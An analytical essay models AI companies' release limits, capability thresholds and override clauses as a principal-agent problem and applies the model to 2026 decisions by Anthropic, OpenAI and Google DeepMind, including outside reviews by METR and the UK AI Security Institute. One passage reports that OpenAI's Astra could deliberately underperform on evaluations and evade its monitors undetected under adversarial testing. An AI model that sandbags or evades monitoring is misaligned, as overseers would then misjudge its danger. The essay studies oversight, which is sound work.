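Terms such as "sufficiently minimize" and "acceptable" can be read in many ways, unlike a numerical limit. Whenever the limit binds, leadership wants more exposure than it allows, so leadership has a reason to choose the loosest reading it can defend. If the intended cap is 0.8 and reasonable people could place it anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, the working cap is 0.9. Errors of interpretation therefore loosen the limit rather than averaging out.

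The cost depends on how much slack the wording leaves. If c is the best cap and the loosest defensible reading lies d above it, the public's expected loss rises by

(1 − c)d² − d³/3,

provided the looser cap does not exceed 1. With c at 0.8, slack of 0.1 adds only 0.0017 to the loss. Slack of 0.2, which raises the working cap to 1, adds 0.0053. Slightly vague wording is therefore almost harmless, and a framework doesn't need to be precise to the last decimal place.

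Slack does more damage when the cap should be strict, because 1 − c is larger. If too much exposure is four times as bad as too little, the best cap is 0.6, and slack of 0.2 adds 0.0133, which is 2.5 times as much as before. Developers should therefore be most precise about their most dangerous models.

At present, the frameworks tend to be least precise about the most advanced capabilities. OpenAI lists its security practices for High models in detail but does not specify the Critical standard. Anthropic makes its clearest promise about known weapons, while for automated research it offers projects and reports. Google DeepMind describes level 2+ with examples such as background checks and makes its recommendation of level 4 depend on the whole field.

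The developers have a reason for using flexible wording. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about future tests and safeguards, and that it found lists of required controls for future models too rigid. A list written today could demand useless precautions or miss the ones that matter. Flexible wording can also allow the limit to be adjusted in light of new evidence. This is valuable if someone without leadership's bias interprets the wording, but if leadership interprets it, the flexibility just gives leadership more discretion.

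One remedy is to write the standard more strictly than intended. If the slack is 0.1 and the intended cap is 0.8, the text should describe a cap of 0.7. If leadership then reads the text literally, the loss would be 0.0317 instead of 0.0293, a small increase in return for protection against generous readings. That increase is even easier to justify where too much exposure is much worse than too little.

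The other remedy is to reduce the slack. OpenAI's process already has staff set a passing score for each safeguard. The company could publish those scores before testing, except where doing so would help attackers. Outsiders could then see whether a safeguard had passed, and leadership would find it harder to choose a convenient meaning of "sufficiently" after seeing the results.

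## Checking who decides that a threshold has been crossed

The cap of 0.8 in the running example applies to every model, because the public knows nothing about any particular one. A capability threshold improves on this by sorting models into groups and setting a tighter limit for the more dangerous group. How much this helps depends mainly on who sorts the models.

### What a verified threshold is worth

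Suppose an outsider can verify whether θ lies between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1. Models with low θ deserve little release, so a model in the lower half has crossed the threshold. The public can now set a separate cap for each half, and by the averaging test the best caps are 0.3 for models that have crossed the threshold and 0.8 for models that haven't.

In the lower half, leadership gets the exposure it wants when θ is below 0.1, which adds 0.004 to the public's expected loss. The cap binds from 0.1 to 0.5, which adds 0.0053. The upper half adds the same amounts, for a total of 0.0187, down from 0.0293 with a single cap. Adding the threshold therefore reduces the loss by as much as the single cap did relative to full discretion. A finer check would reduce it further. If the outsider could tell which third of the range θ was in, the loss would fall to 0.0093, and the public would do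 best to fix exposure at the middle of each third, leaving leadership no choice.

Now suppose that leadership reports the half itself, with no check and no penalty for a false report. If θ is below 0.1, leadership wants no more than 0.3 and doesn't mind which cap applies. Anywhere else in the lower half it wants more than 0.3, so it reports the upper half. It can then do as it likes, because it wants at most 0.7 and the cap is 0.8. Only the looser cap constrains leadership, and the loss returns to 0.0293. A framework with thresholds that leadership applies to itself can look much stricter than a single cap without protecting the public any better.

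Leadership's temptation to claim the upper half varies by model. Doing so spares leadership a loss of (θ − 0.1)², which is 0.01 when θ is 0.2 but 0.16 when θ is 0.5. The temptation is therefore strongest for models just on the dangerous side of the line, which are also the hardest to classify by testing.

Leadership doesn't have to misreport anything if it can redefine the threshold. Suppose the caps stay at 0.3 and 0.8, but leadership decides that only models with θ below 0.4 count as having crossed the threshold. The public then loses about a sixth of the threshold's value. If only models with θ below 0.3 count, the public loses half.

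In this example, leadership never has a reason to disclose that a model has crossed the threshold, yet both Anthropic and OpenAI did so in the second half of 2026. Such an announcement may mean that leadership cares about honesty or its reputation, or that the law punishes false statements. It may also mean that the stricter limit isn't very strict, so admitting a crossing has little downside for leadership.

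### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and judge whether a risk assessment is adequate. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes judgment calls on how to interpret the text. The current officer, Sam McCandlish, is one of the company's founders, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Finding that a model has crossed a threshold would restrain both officers, but the board ordinarily doesn't have to approve their decision on whether it has.

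Anthropic has redefined the threshold for automated research twice since the February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0. In that version, the threshold was AI that compressed two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic explained in April that this could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. In version 3.1, it chose the first meaning. The company wrote on its website that this did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the policy's changelog mentions "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

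The second change, in version 3.4, excluded a steady or slowing pace. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. The company conceded that this idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Both changes made the threshold harder to cross. If it meant doubling researchers' productivity, Anthropic would probably have crossed it by October, when staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but even a sixth of the reported speedup would double productivity. The changes do have a reasonable rationale, because faster researchers still have to wait for training runs, so doubling their productivity doesn't double progress. But leadership proposed both changes as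 its models were approaching the threshold, when a new definition deserves the most suspicion.

Anthropic had already found the question hard to answer. In February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It found that Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and too coarse a set of answers, and had counted one missing response as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

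The next report, in August, was firmer in its public version than in its private one. Publicly, the company acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and judged it more likely too high than too low, but added that the company's overall speedup might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

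METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it. Anthropic's public answer of "no" was therefore defensible, but it omitted most of the doubt about whether they had.

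The doubt remained even with more data. On the same day, METR published a broader study based on extensive internal records, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Brinsa writes that METR's main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, while other assumptions that mostly fit the data about equally well gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold looked already crossed, in a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

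A measurement this uncertain cannot show whether progress has passed a factor of exactly 2. The outcome therefore depends on how the decision-maker, which under Anthropic's policy is leadership, handles that uncertainty.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner traces how the wording changed. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the final version, it explained that it had based this determination on its general pace and its expectations for future models, not on observations of existing ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that this model had not met the threshold, though it called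 the assessment uncertain.

The choice of document matters because US securities law can make a company liable to investors for misleading statements in such a filing. This brings the filing closer to the verified case in the running example, although the law protects investors rather than the public. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

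A company that relies on expectations can act earlier than one that waits for a benchmark trend, which shows faster progress only after the research behind it is over. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing, and Anthropic did not say in the filing which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

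The determination changed little about what leadership may do. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would publish further reports. Its plan for this threshold consists of security projects, logging, testing and reports, none of which lowers the permitted exposure. The delay of 30 November came twenty days after the determination, but the plan did not require it.

It is unclear whether the determination triggers Anthropic's requirement for outside review, which applies to significantly redacted Risk Reports on "highly capable" models. Since the determination is based on future models, leadership could argue that no existing model qualifies. Anthropic's admission is good evidence that it will report a crossing when the consequences are mild, but weaker evidence of what it would report if a crossing meant stopping.

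### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

A model crosses OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it passes either of two tests. The first is whether it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is whether it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

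OpenAI began tightening security in early August, when it could not rule out that Astra had this level of capability but had not yet proved it. Over the following weeks, its staff gathered the evidence that OpenAI published on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but the company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. Staff therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a widely used browser component. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

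The definition refers to "many" critical systems, and the published trials cover only a few, so OpenAI seems to have taken the stricter option when in some doubt. It made that judgment itself. Leadership had the final decision, but the company wrote only "we" in its announcements about Astra and did not identify who had signed off.

The sequence of events does not fit well with the rule that a Critical rating halts development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. The two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face incident and ended before the formal rating. OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. It said in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards were already sufficient for release, and the model was on sale two days later.

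The safeguards may still be good. OpenAI initially restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It also reported that, in its tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring add further protection. But leadership had, in effect, truthfully reported that the model was in the lower half and then decided for itself which cap applied. A company that chooses the cap itself loses little discretion by reporting truthfully.

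On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published outside evidence on OpenAI's Critical rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in mid-November, was $168. The institute concluded that the result supports the Critical rating for both models.

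The test has limits. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test also took place almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, too late to influence the decision. Because the institute switched the safeguards off, it checked only how capable the models were, not whether OpenAI had reduced the risk enough to release them.

In the running example, reports that a model has *not* crossed the threshold need the most checking. Leadership gains nothing by falsely reporting that a model has crossed it, so those reports need little. The institute's most useful finding here may be that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same network. OpenAI had rated that model High rather than Critical, and the model's failure is some independent support for the lower rating. Results from one network aren't conclusive, but such tests would be valuable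 if they were run before release and covered every model that a developer places just below a threshold.

Honest developers may also misjudge whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI found that when its staff pushed Astra to evade its monitors in adversarial tests, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI otherwise found Astra better behaved than its predecessor. But a capability test works only if the model is trying, so if a future model held back of its own accord, leadership could sincerely report a dangerous model as safe, and an outsider running the same tests would agree.

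### Whether the limits reward finding out

In the running example so far, leadership already knows θ. In practice, finding out takes staff time and computing power and causes delay, and the limits affect whether leadership makes the effort.

*The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay 2005) studies an agent who wants the same decision as the principal once the facts are known, but who must put in the effort to collect them. Even though the agent is unbiased, the principal can gain by forbidding moderate decisions. An agent who knows little would choose a moderate decision, so removing that option makes staying uninformed worse for the agent.

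For example, when b is 0, an agent who hasn't investigated picks 0.5, the average, and expects a loss of 0.0833. If everything between 0.4 and 0.6 is forbidden, this agent must choose 0.4 or 0.6, which adds 0.01 to the expected loss. An agent who has investigated is affected only when θ falls inside the forbidden range, which adds just 0.0007 on average. The restriction therefore raises the expected loss 15 times as much for an agent who hasn't investigated as for one who has.

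Ball and Gao later extended this to a biased agent by combining a cap with a gap around the choice the agent prefers when uninformed. With b back at 0.2, leadership that hasn't tested its model wants exposure of 0.7. Suppose the public permits everything up to 0.61, and also exactly 0.8. Leadership then releases untested models at 0.61, and the public's expected loss from them falls from 0.123 to 0.095. If leadership does test, the gap raises the public's loss only from 0.0293 to 0.0299. Leadership's benefit from testing grows by about 12%.

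The burden of proof has a much larger effect. Suppose the two caps are 0.3 and 0.8, and testing reveals θ to leadership but shows the public only whether the model belongs in the lower or upper half. One possible rule requires evidence of danger to lower the cap, so the cap is 0.8 unless tests show that the model belongs in the lower half. Another requires a case for safety to raise the cap, so the cap is 0.3 unless tests show that the model belongs in the upper half.

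| | Waiting for evidence of danger | Requiring a case for safety |
|---|---|---|
| What leadership does without testing | Chooses 0.7 | Chooses 0.3, the cap |
| Leadership's own expected loss without testing | 0.083 | 0.243 |
| Leadership's own expected loss with testing | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| What testing is worth to leadership | 0.041 | 0.201 |

Leadership would therefore pay about five times as much to test under a rule that requires a case for safety as under one that requires evidence of danger. Under the first rule, it also gains nothing by hiding bad results, because the lower cap applies if it reports nothing. Under the second, it does best to test in private and withhold any results in the lower half.

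Requiring a case for safety will hold back good models when testing is too expensive or can't give a clear answer. But if leadership never tests, the public's expected loss is 0.123 under either rule. Since requiring a case for safety errs toward too little exposure and the other rule errs toward too much, requiring the case is better even when nobody investigates if too much exposure does more harm.

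Anthropic moved toward this approach in October 2024, when version 2.0 of its policy replaced fixed tests chosen in advance with a requirement for "an affirmative case" that models were sufficiently far from its thresholds. The current policy is closer to waiting for evidence, since a model counts as having crossed the research threshold only if Anthropic determines that it has. The company softened this by counting expected acceleration and requiring only that AI's contribution be plausible. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before releasing a model at a critical level, but only after its own staff have concluded that the model is at that level. OpenAI put the burden of proof on showing safety in August, when it acted because it could not rule out danger, although its framework also allowed the Safety Advisory Group to ask for more evidence first.

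Anthropic's early record shows what can go wrong with testing. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four shortfalls:

- It completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy, although one reading of the policy required it to amend the text first.
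- Some evaluations lacked basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, staff had not designed the tests to show that a model was a full sixfold increase in scale away from danger, as the policy envisaged.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and the late evaluations matter little. The missing methods are more worrying because leaving them out can only make a model look weaker than it is. If a rule allows release until tests show danger, a test that understates the model's capabilities favors release, and leadership has no commercial reason to improve it. If the company instead had to persuade a skeptical outsider that the model was safe, the test's weakness would count against release.

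The company deserves credit for publishing the list. However, its remedies included extending the testing interval from three months to six and making the policy more flexible. It argued that the short interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of developing better methods. That may be right, but once again the company that missed the requirement also rewrote it. A case for safety has the effects in the table only if someone other than leadership decides whether it is good enough.

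### What outside reviewers can check

An outsider doesn't have to check every model to deter false reports. In the running example, leadership can gain at most 0.16 from a false report. If it expects an outsider to check half of its reports, a penalty of 0.32, measured on leadership's own scale of loss, is enough to keep it honest. But a voluntary framework attaches no fixed penalty to a wrong finding, so the deterrent is largely embarrassment.

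Outsiders also have to be accurate. Suppose they catch every dangerous model but sometimes flag a safe one, which then gets a cap of 0.3 instead of 0.8. If they flag more than about 10% of safe models, the public would do better to drop the threshold and keep the single cap of 0.8, unless the lower cap were raised to allow for mistakes. Leadership should therefore be able to answer a flag with further evidence, as long as someone else judges that evidence.

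Most outside work so far has not been designed to verify claims about thresholds. METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its September release and ran five kinds of task. It said the work was "not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any specific threshold (METR, 2026). METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but its observations dated from 23 September, almost seven weeks before that model's release. In both cases METR worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR approved the final text.

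Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under even stricter terms. They disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Even an unused veto weakens this kind of check, because readers see only the reviews that a company has allowed to appear.

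METR's November assessment went much further. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. Brinsa writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could decline individual requests and METR neither sought nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

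That reason is hard to dismiss, since publishing ways to speed up AI research might increase the danger. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers got an outsider's verdict on the threshold but had to take most of the reasoning on trust. This is still a large improvement on taking leadership's word, because METR doesn't gain from a release. For the verified threshold in the running example, the public needs only a reliable answer about which half θ is in, not the underlying data.

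Anthropic's policy partly protects reviewers' independence. A reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in the company, and its success should not depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar firms. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers get the Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it and have about 30 days to comment. Employees provide another check. They can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least 200 of them must receive the unredacted report. Before July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to it.

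Embedded evaluators could solve the problem of timing. Much of the evidence about Anthropic's acceleration came from models it had not released. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. An evaluator with an employee's access would see a model when staff begin using it, and would notice if leadership's private estimate was less certain than its public one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's listing documents that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but wants its other proposals for slowing down to apply across the industry.

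Even if outside evaluators had access to a model, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still decide whether it had crossed a threshold. To get the full benefit of verification, the company would have to treat the model as having crossed unless the evaluators agreed that it hadn't, and let them publish their finding on that question alone without its approval. Few organizations could do this work, and the rule would give them considerable power over a company's products. It would also put pressure on the evaluators, who might hesitate to report an unwelcome finding if the company could end their access afterward. A law or contract guaranteeing access for a fixed term would reduce that pressure.

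## Judging override and competitor clauses

Even if an outsider classified every model correctly, leadership might get around the limit by using an override clause, or a competitor clause once a rival acts. How much either clause weakens the limit depends on what leadership loses by using it and on who else has to agree.

### What an override should cost

The owner of the workshop might let her manager exceed his $10,000 limit if he fills in a form. She would want him to do so only when the machines need more than $12,000 of work, because the limit then leaves more than $2,000 of work undone, which is worse for her than the $2,000 he overspends when he is free to choose. But the manager wants to exceed the limit whenever the machines need more than $8,000 of work. The form should therefore be tiresome enough that he fills it in only when they need more than $12,000. At $12,000 he wants to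 spend $14,000, so filling in the form should bother him as much as being $4,000 short, which is twice his $2,000 bias.

The same reasoning works in the running example. Let K be what an override costs leadership, measured on its own scale of loss. Leadership held at the cap loses (θ + b − c)², so it will pay K and take the exposure it wants whenever

(θ + b − c)² > K.

The public loses b² when leadership overrides, so it gains from an override only if the cap would hold exposure more than b too low. That happens when θ is above c + b. At that point leadership is 2b short of what it wants, so the two conditions coincide at

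K = 4b²,

which is 0.16 when b is 0.2.

| Cost of the override, K | Leadership uses it when θ is above | Public's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.0400 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.0383 |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.0347 |
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.0310 |
| 0.16 | 1 | 0.0293 |

If an override costs 0.01, leadership overrides the cap for 30% of models, and the public's loss is close to the 0.04 it would suffer under full discretion. The cap keeps only about a sixth of its value.

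With an override cost of 0.16, leadership never overrides the cap for any model the public had in mind when it set the limit, because θ never exceeds 1 for those models. The clause is therefore useful only in situations that nobody planned for. Suppose a wave of cyberattacks makes defenders urgently need a model that the company has kept in-house, and θ is 1.3. The public would lose 0.25 if exposure stayed at 0.8, but 0.04 if leadership overrode the cap. Leadership readily accepts the override cost of 0.16 because the cap leaves exposure 0.7 below the level it wants.

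Nobody can measure K directly, but an outsider can count overrides. If leadership overrides the limit for ordinary releases, either overriding it is too easy or the limit is too strict. Having no overrides is harder to interpret, since the limit may never have stopped leadership from doing something it wanted to do.

The right penalty for an override rises with the square of the bias. If b is really 0.4, the penalty should be 0.64. Leadership with that bias, facing a cap of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.16, would override for a fifth of models, though the public would not want it to override for any. The penalty should also be higher if too much exposure is worse than too little. If it is four times as bad, the best cap is 0.6 and the right penalty is 0.36. A company may be unable to impose a penalty that large on its own leaders, so exceptions that rely on evidence or on someone else's agreement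 are worth considering.

### Exceptions that require a check

Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study a principal who can pay to verify what the agent knows. If verification is cheap enough, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause. The agent either chooses freely up to the cap or requests verification. If verification shows that a decision above the cap is justified, he gets the one the principal would have chosen, which is lower than the one he would have preferred.

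When verification is more expensive, the principal may do better to require it only for mid-range decisions and leave low and high ones unchecked. That would be hard to defend for AI releases, since the highest exposures can do the most harm. However, Halac and Yared also find that the simple escape clause is always best if the principal can't commit to making a deliberately bad decision after a check. That inability seems realistic for an AI company. Once a trusted check had shown that a model was fit for wide release, few boards would hold it back just to preserve a rule's effect on future behavior.

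In the running example, suppose a check reveals θ exactly and adds 0.01 to the public's loss. Adding an escape clause to the cap of 0.8 then reduces the public's loss only slightly, from 0.0293 to 0.0280, because a check is worthwhile only when θ is above 0.9.

The public gains far more if it also lowers the cap. The best rule allows exposure of only 0.1 without a check. If leadership asks for a check and θ turns out to be above 0.2, the model gets exactly the exposure the public wants. The public's loss falls to 0.0087, the same as under an ordinary cap with a leadership bias of 0.1. In this example, checking helps whenever the check itself causes a loss of less than b², or 0.04, because the public loses that much each time leadership chooses freely.

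If reliable checks were easy to run, they should be a routine condition of wide release rather than an exception. Checks on automated research are not yet easy or reliable. METR spent more than two months with Anthropic's records and still could not determine whether progress had passed a factor of 2. A narrower claim, such as whether a classifier withstands a given kind of attack, should be easier to check.

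OpenAI already has a rule of this form for a smaller decision. It sets a 30-minute deadline for ruling out a serious security alert, and the activity continues only if someone verifies that the alert is false, though the people checking are employees.

None of the three companies requires an outside check before its leadership can depart from advice. OpenAI has started to build the capacity for one. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The pilot includes a procedure for resolving disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. OpenAI could make the pilot part of an escape clause by letting leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice only when such an assessor supported the safety case.

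### Exceptions that require consent

A framework could instead let leadership exceed the limit whenever another party agrees. *On the Optimal Allocation of Policy-Making* (Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet, 2024) compares two ways of restraining politicians. In both, two factions disagree about policy, and either may be in power when an unexpected event calls for a response. Under executive delegation, the faction in power must choose from a fixed set of policies. Under legislative bargaining, it can also choose a policy outside the set if the other faction agrees.

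Bargaining is better for society when the politicians' shared bias is small compared with the disagreement between the factions. Society's preferred policy then lies between the two factions' favorites, and so does anything they agree on. If the bias is large, both factions want to move policy away from what society wants, so their agreement doesn't protect society, which does better with a narrow mandate and no exceptions. If the two factions want the same policy, requiring consent adds no limit.

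Dovis and colleagues also find that when society's preferences lie between those of the factions, the faction in power should have only a few separate policies that it can choose alone, because every extra option strengthens its bargaining position. Policy then changes little after small shocks but responds flexibly to large ones, when both factions want to act. Their example is American transfer programs, which barely respond to ordinary business cycles but expanded with support from both parties after the 2008 recession and the Covid pandemic.

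An approver at an AI company works in much the same way. Suppose leadership can raise exposure above 0.8 only if an approver who also knows θ accepts its proposal, and exposure stays at 0.8 otherwise. Leadership will then propose the exposure it wants, or the most the approver will accept if that is lower.

| Approver's bias | Public's expected loss |
|---|---|
| −0.1 (stricter than the public) | 0.0273 |
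| 0 (same as the public) | 0.0293 |
| 0.1 (halfway to leadership) | 0.0367 |
| 0.2 (same as leadership) | 0.0400 |

An approver who is slightly stricter than the public does best, because the public's ideal then lies between the approver's and leadership's. An approver who wants exactly what the public wants makes no difference in ordinary states, because leadership asks for as much as the approver will accept. That approver still allows a useful response in an emergency. An approver halfway between the public and leadership loses more than two-thirds of the cap's value.

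The approver also needs its own evidence. By the averaging test, 0.8 is already the best single exposure for the models that leadership wants to release more widely, so a board that shares the public's wishes and knows nothing else should always refuse. A board that approves without that evidence either trusts leadership or shares its bias.

### Who can say no at OpenAI

OpenAI gives the final decision to "OpenAI Leadership", which it defines as the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards, and it can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without it. OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster", so it can't delay a release by withholding its opinion.

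The group is not very independent. Leadership appoints its members and its chair, and the chair makes final decisions when needed. Members serve for one year and need leadership's approval to stay on, so someone who often recommends against release could quietly lose the position. OpenAI also asks the group to aim for recommendations that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. That is reasonable, but it encourages the group to propose a smaller fix instead of a delay.

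The group's advice also depends on the staff who test the models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. The company disputes this and says the team still exists.

Rejecting the group's advice does expose leadership to some scrutiny. OpenAI records the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of its recommendation, subject to limits for sensitive information. An unpopular override could therefore become widely known inside the company and probably outside it. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning, possibly in summary or with redactions, but does not specifically promise to reveal that leadership overruled the group.

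The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Altman left the committee in 2024, which makes it more independent of him. But leadership does not need the board's agreement beforehand, and the possibility of reversal is a weak deterrent by itself. If the board reverses an override and imposes no penalty, leadership ends up at the limit, where it would have been anyway. If the board lets the override stand, leadership gets the exposure it wanted. Leadership therefore risks only embarrassment by attempting an override. Some releases also cannot be fully reversed.

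OpenAI's override therefore seems to carry a much smaller penalty than the theory recommends. The recommended penalty would be as unwelcome to leadership as having a model's exposure held 0.4 below the level it wants, on a scale that runs from no use at all to the widest release. A recorded disagreement and a possible board review seem unlikely to be that unwelcome. Board review would be a stronger deterrent if the board had already reversed several decisions, because leaders might then fear losing their authority or their jobs.

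### Who can say no at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has no equivalent of the Safety Advisory Group for leadership to overrule. Its experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues criticize it, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say. In ordinary cases, the two officers can disregard internal criticism without anyone else's consent. They promptly report their decision, along with the criticism, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

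The procedure changes when a major part of the argument for going ahead is marginal risk, meaning that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Either can refuse, so the more reluctant of the two sets the limit. This is the closest the three frameworks come to the consent rule of Dovis and colleagues, and it applies where competition is likely to make leadership most eager to release.

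The trust is also better placed than most boards to gather evidence, because it receives regular briefings and can ask for an external review. It is not fully independent, because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can reportedly remove the trustees.

The consent rule has two gaps. Anthropic does not assign anyone outside leadership to decide whether marginal risk plays a "major role", so the officers can avoid the vote by arguing that the risk is low in absolute terms, even if a rival's release made them want to move quickly. The vote may also come when people are already using the model, because the officers need approval for a periodic Risk Report rather than for a particular model. The board and the trust would have more power if a release had to wait for their vote.

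At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve each release in advance, and no clause lets leadership overrule that body. On paper, this is stricter than OpenAI's procedure.

But Google DeepMind doesn't identify the body, its members or who appoints them. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures" without specifying who makes the final decision. If the members answer to the executives who want the release, their bias may be close to leadership's, and the approval requirement would place almost no limit on leadership's discretion. The company also aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Such an admission could harm the company, and it doesn't commit to making one.

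| Procedure | Consent needed before going ahead | What going ahead against advice costs | Independence of the approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None beyond leadership | A record, possible embarrassment and possible reversal by the board | Leadership appoints the advisers; the board is more independent but acts afterward |
| Anthropic, ordinary case | None beyond the two officers | A published Risk Report and prompt notice to the board and trust | The officers approve their own decision |
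| Anthropic, when marginal risk plays a major role | Board and trust, though the timing is unclear | Persuading both, plus extra disclosures | Fairly high for the trust |
| Google DeepMind | An internal body | Unknown, since no clause allows it | Unknown |

### When a rival moves first

Suppose a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. An informed public may now want this developer's model to have more exposure. People who want to misuse such a model can use the rival's, so restricting this developer's prevents less harm. Defenders may also need a tool as capable as the one attackers have. Let δ be the amount by which the public's ideal exposure rises in every state.

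Leadership's bias may rise too, by Δb, because waiting now means losing customers to the rival. The public's ideal exposure then runs from δ to 1 + δ, and the best cap lies below the top of that range by the new bias:

c = 1 + δ − (b + Δb).

The best cap therefore moves by δ − Δb, so it should rise only if the rival's release has changed what the public wants by more than it has increased leadership's bias.

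For example, suppose δ is 0.1 and the bias rises from 0.2 to 0.35. The public wants 0.1 more exposure than before, and leadership wants 0.25 more. The best cap falls from 0.8 to 0.75. A somewhat wider release would now be right, but leadership can be trusted less to decide how much wider.

| Response to the rival's release | Public's expected loss |
|---|---|
| Lower the cap to 0.75 | 0.0653 |
| Keep it at 0.8 | 0.0662 |
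| Raise it by δ, to 0.9 | 0.0721 |
| Remove it | 0.1225 |

Ignoring the rival is almost as good as finding the best cap, which is useful because nobody can measure δ or Δb precisely. Removing the limit nearly doubles the loss. The right burden to place on an override also rises, from 0.16 to 0.49, so an override that was burdensome enough before the rival's release may now be far too easy to use.

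The cap should rise if δ is larger than Δb. That could be the case when the rival's model is already helping criminals find software flaws, because defenders may urgently need a better model. For biological weapons, δ is probably smaller, because a second model does less to help defenders.

### What the competitor clauses allow

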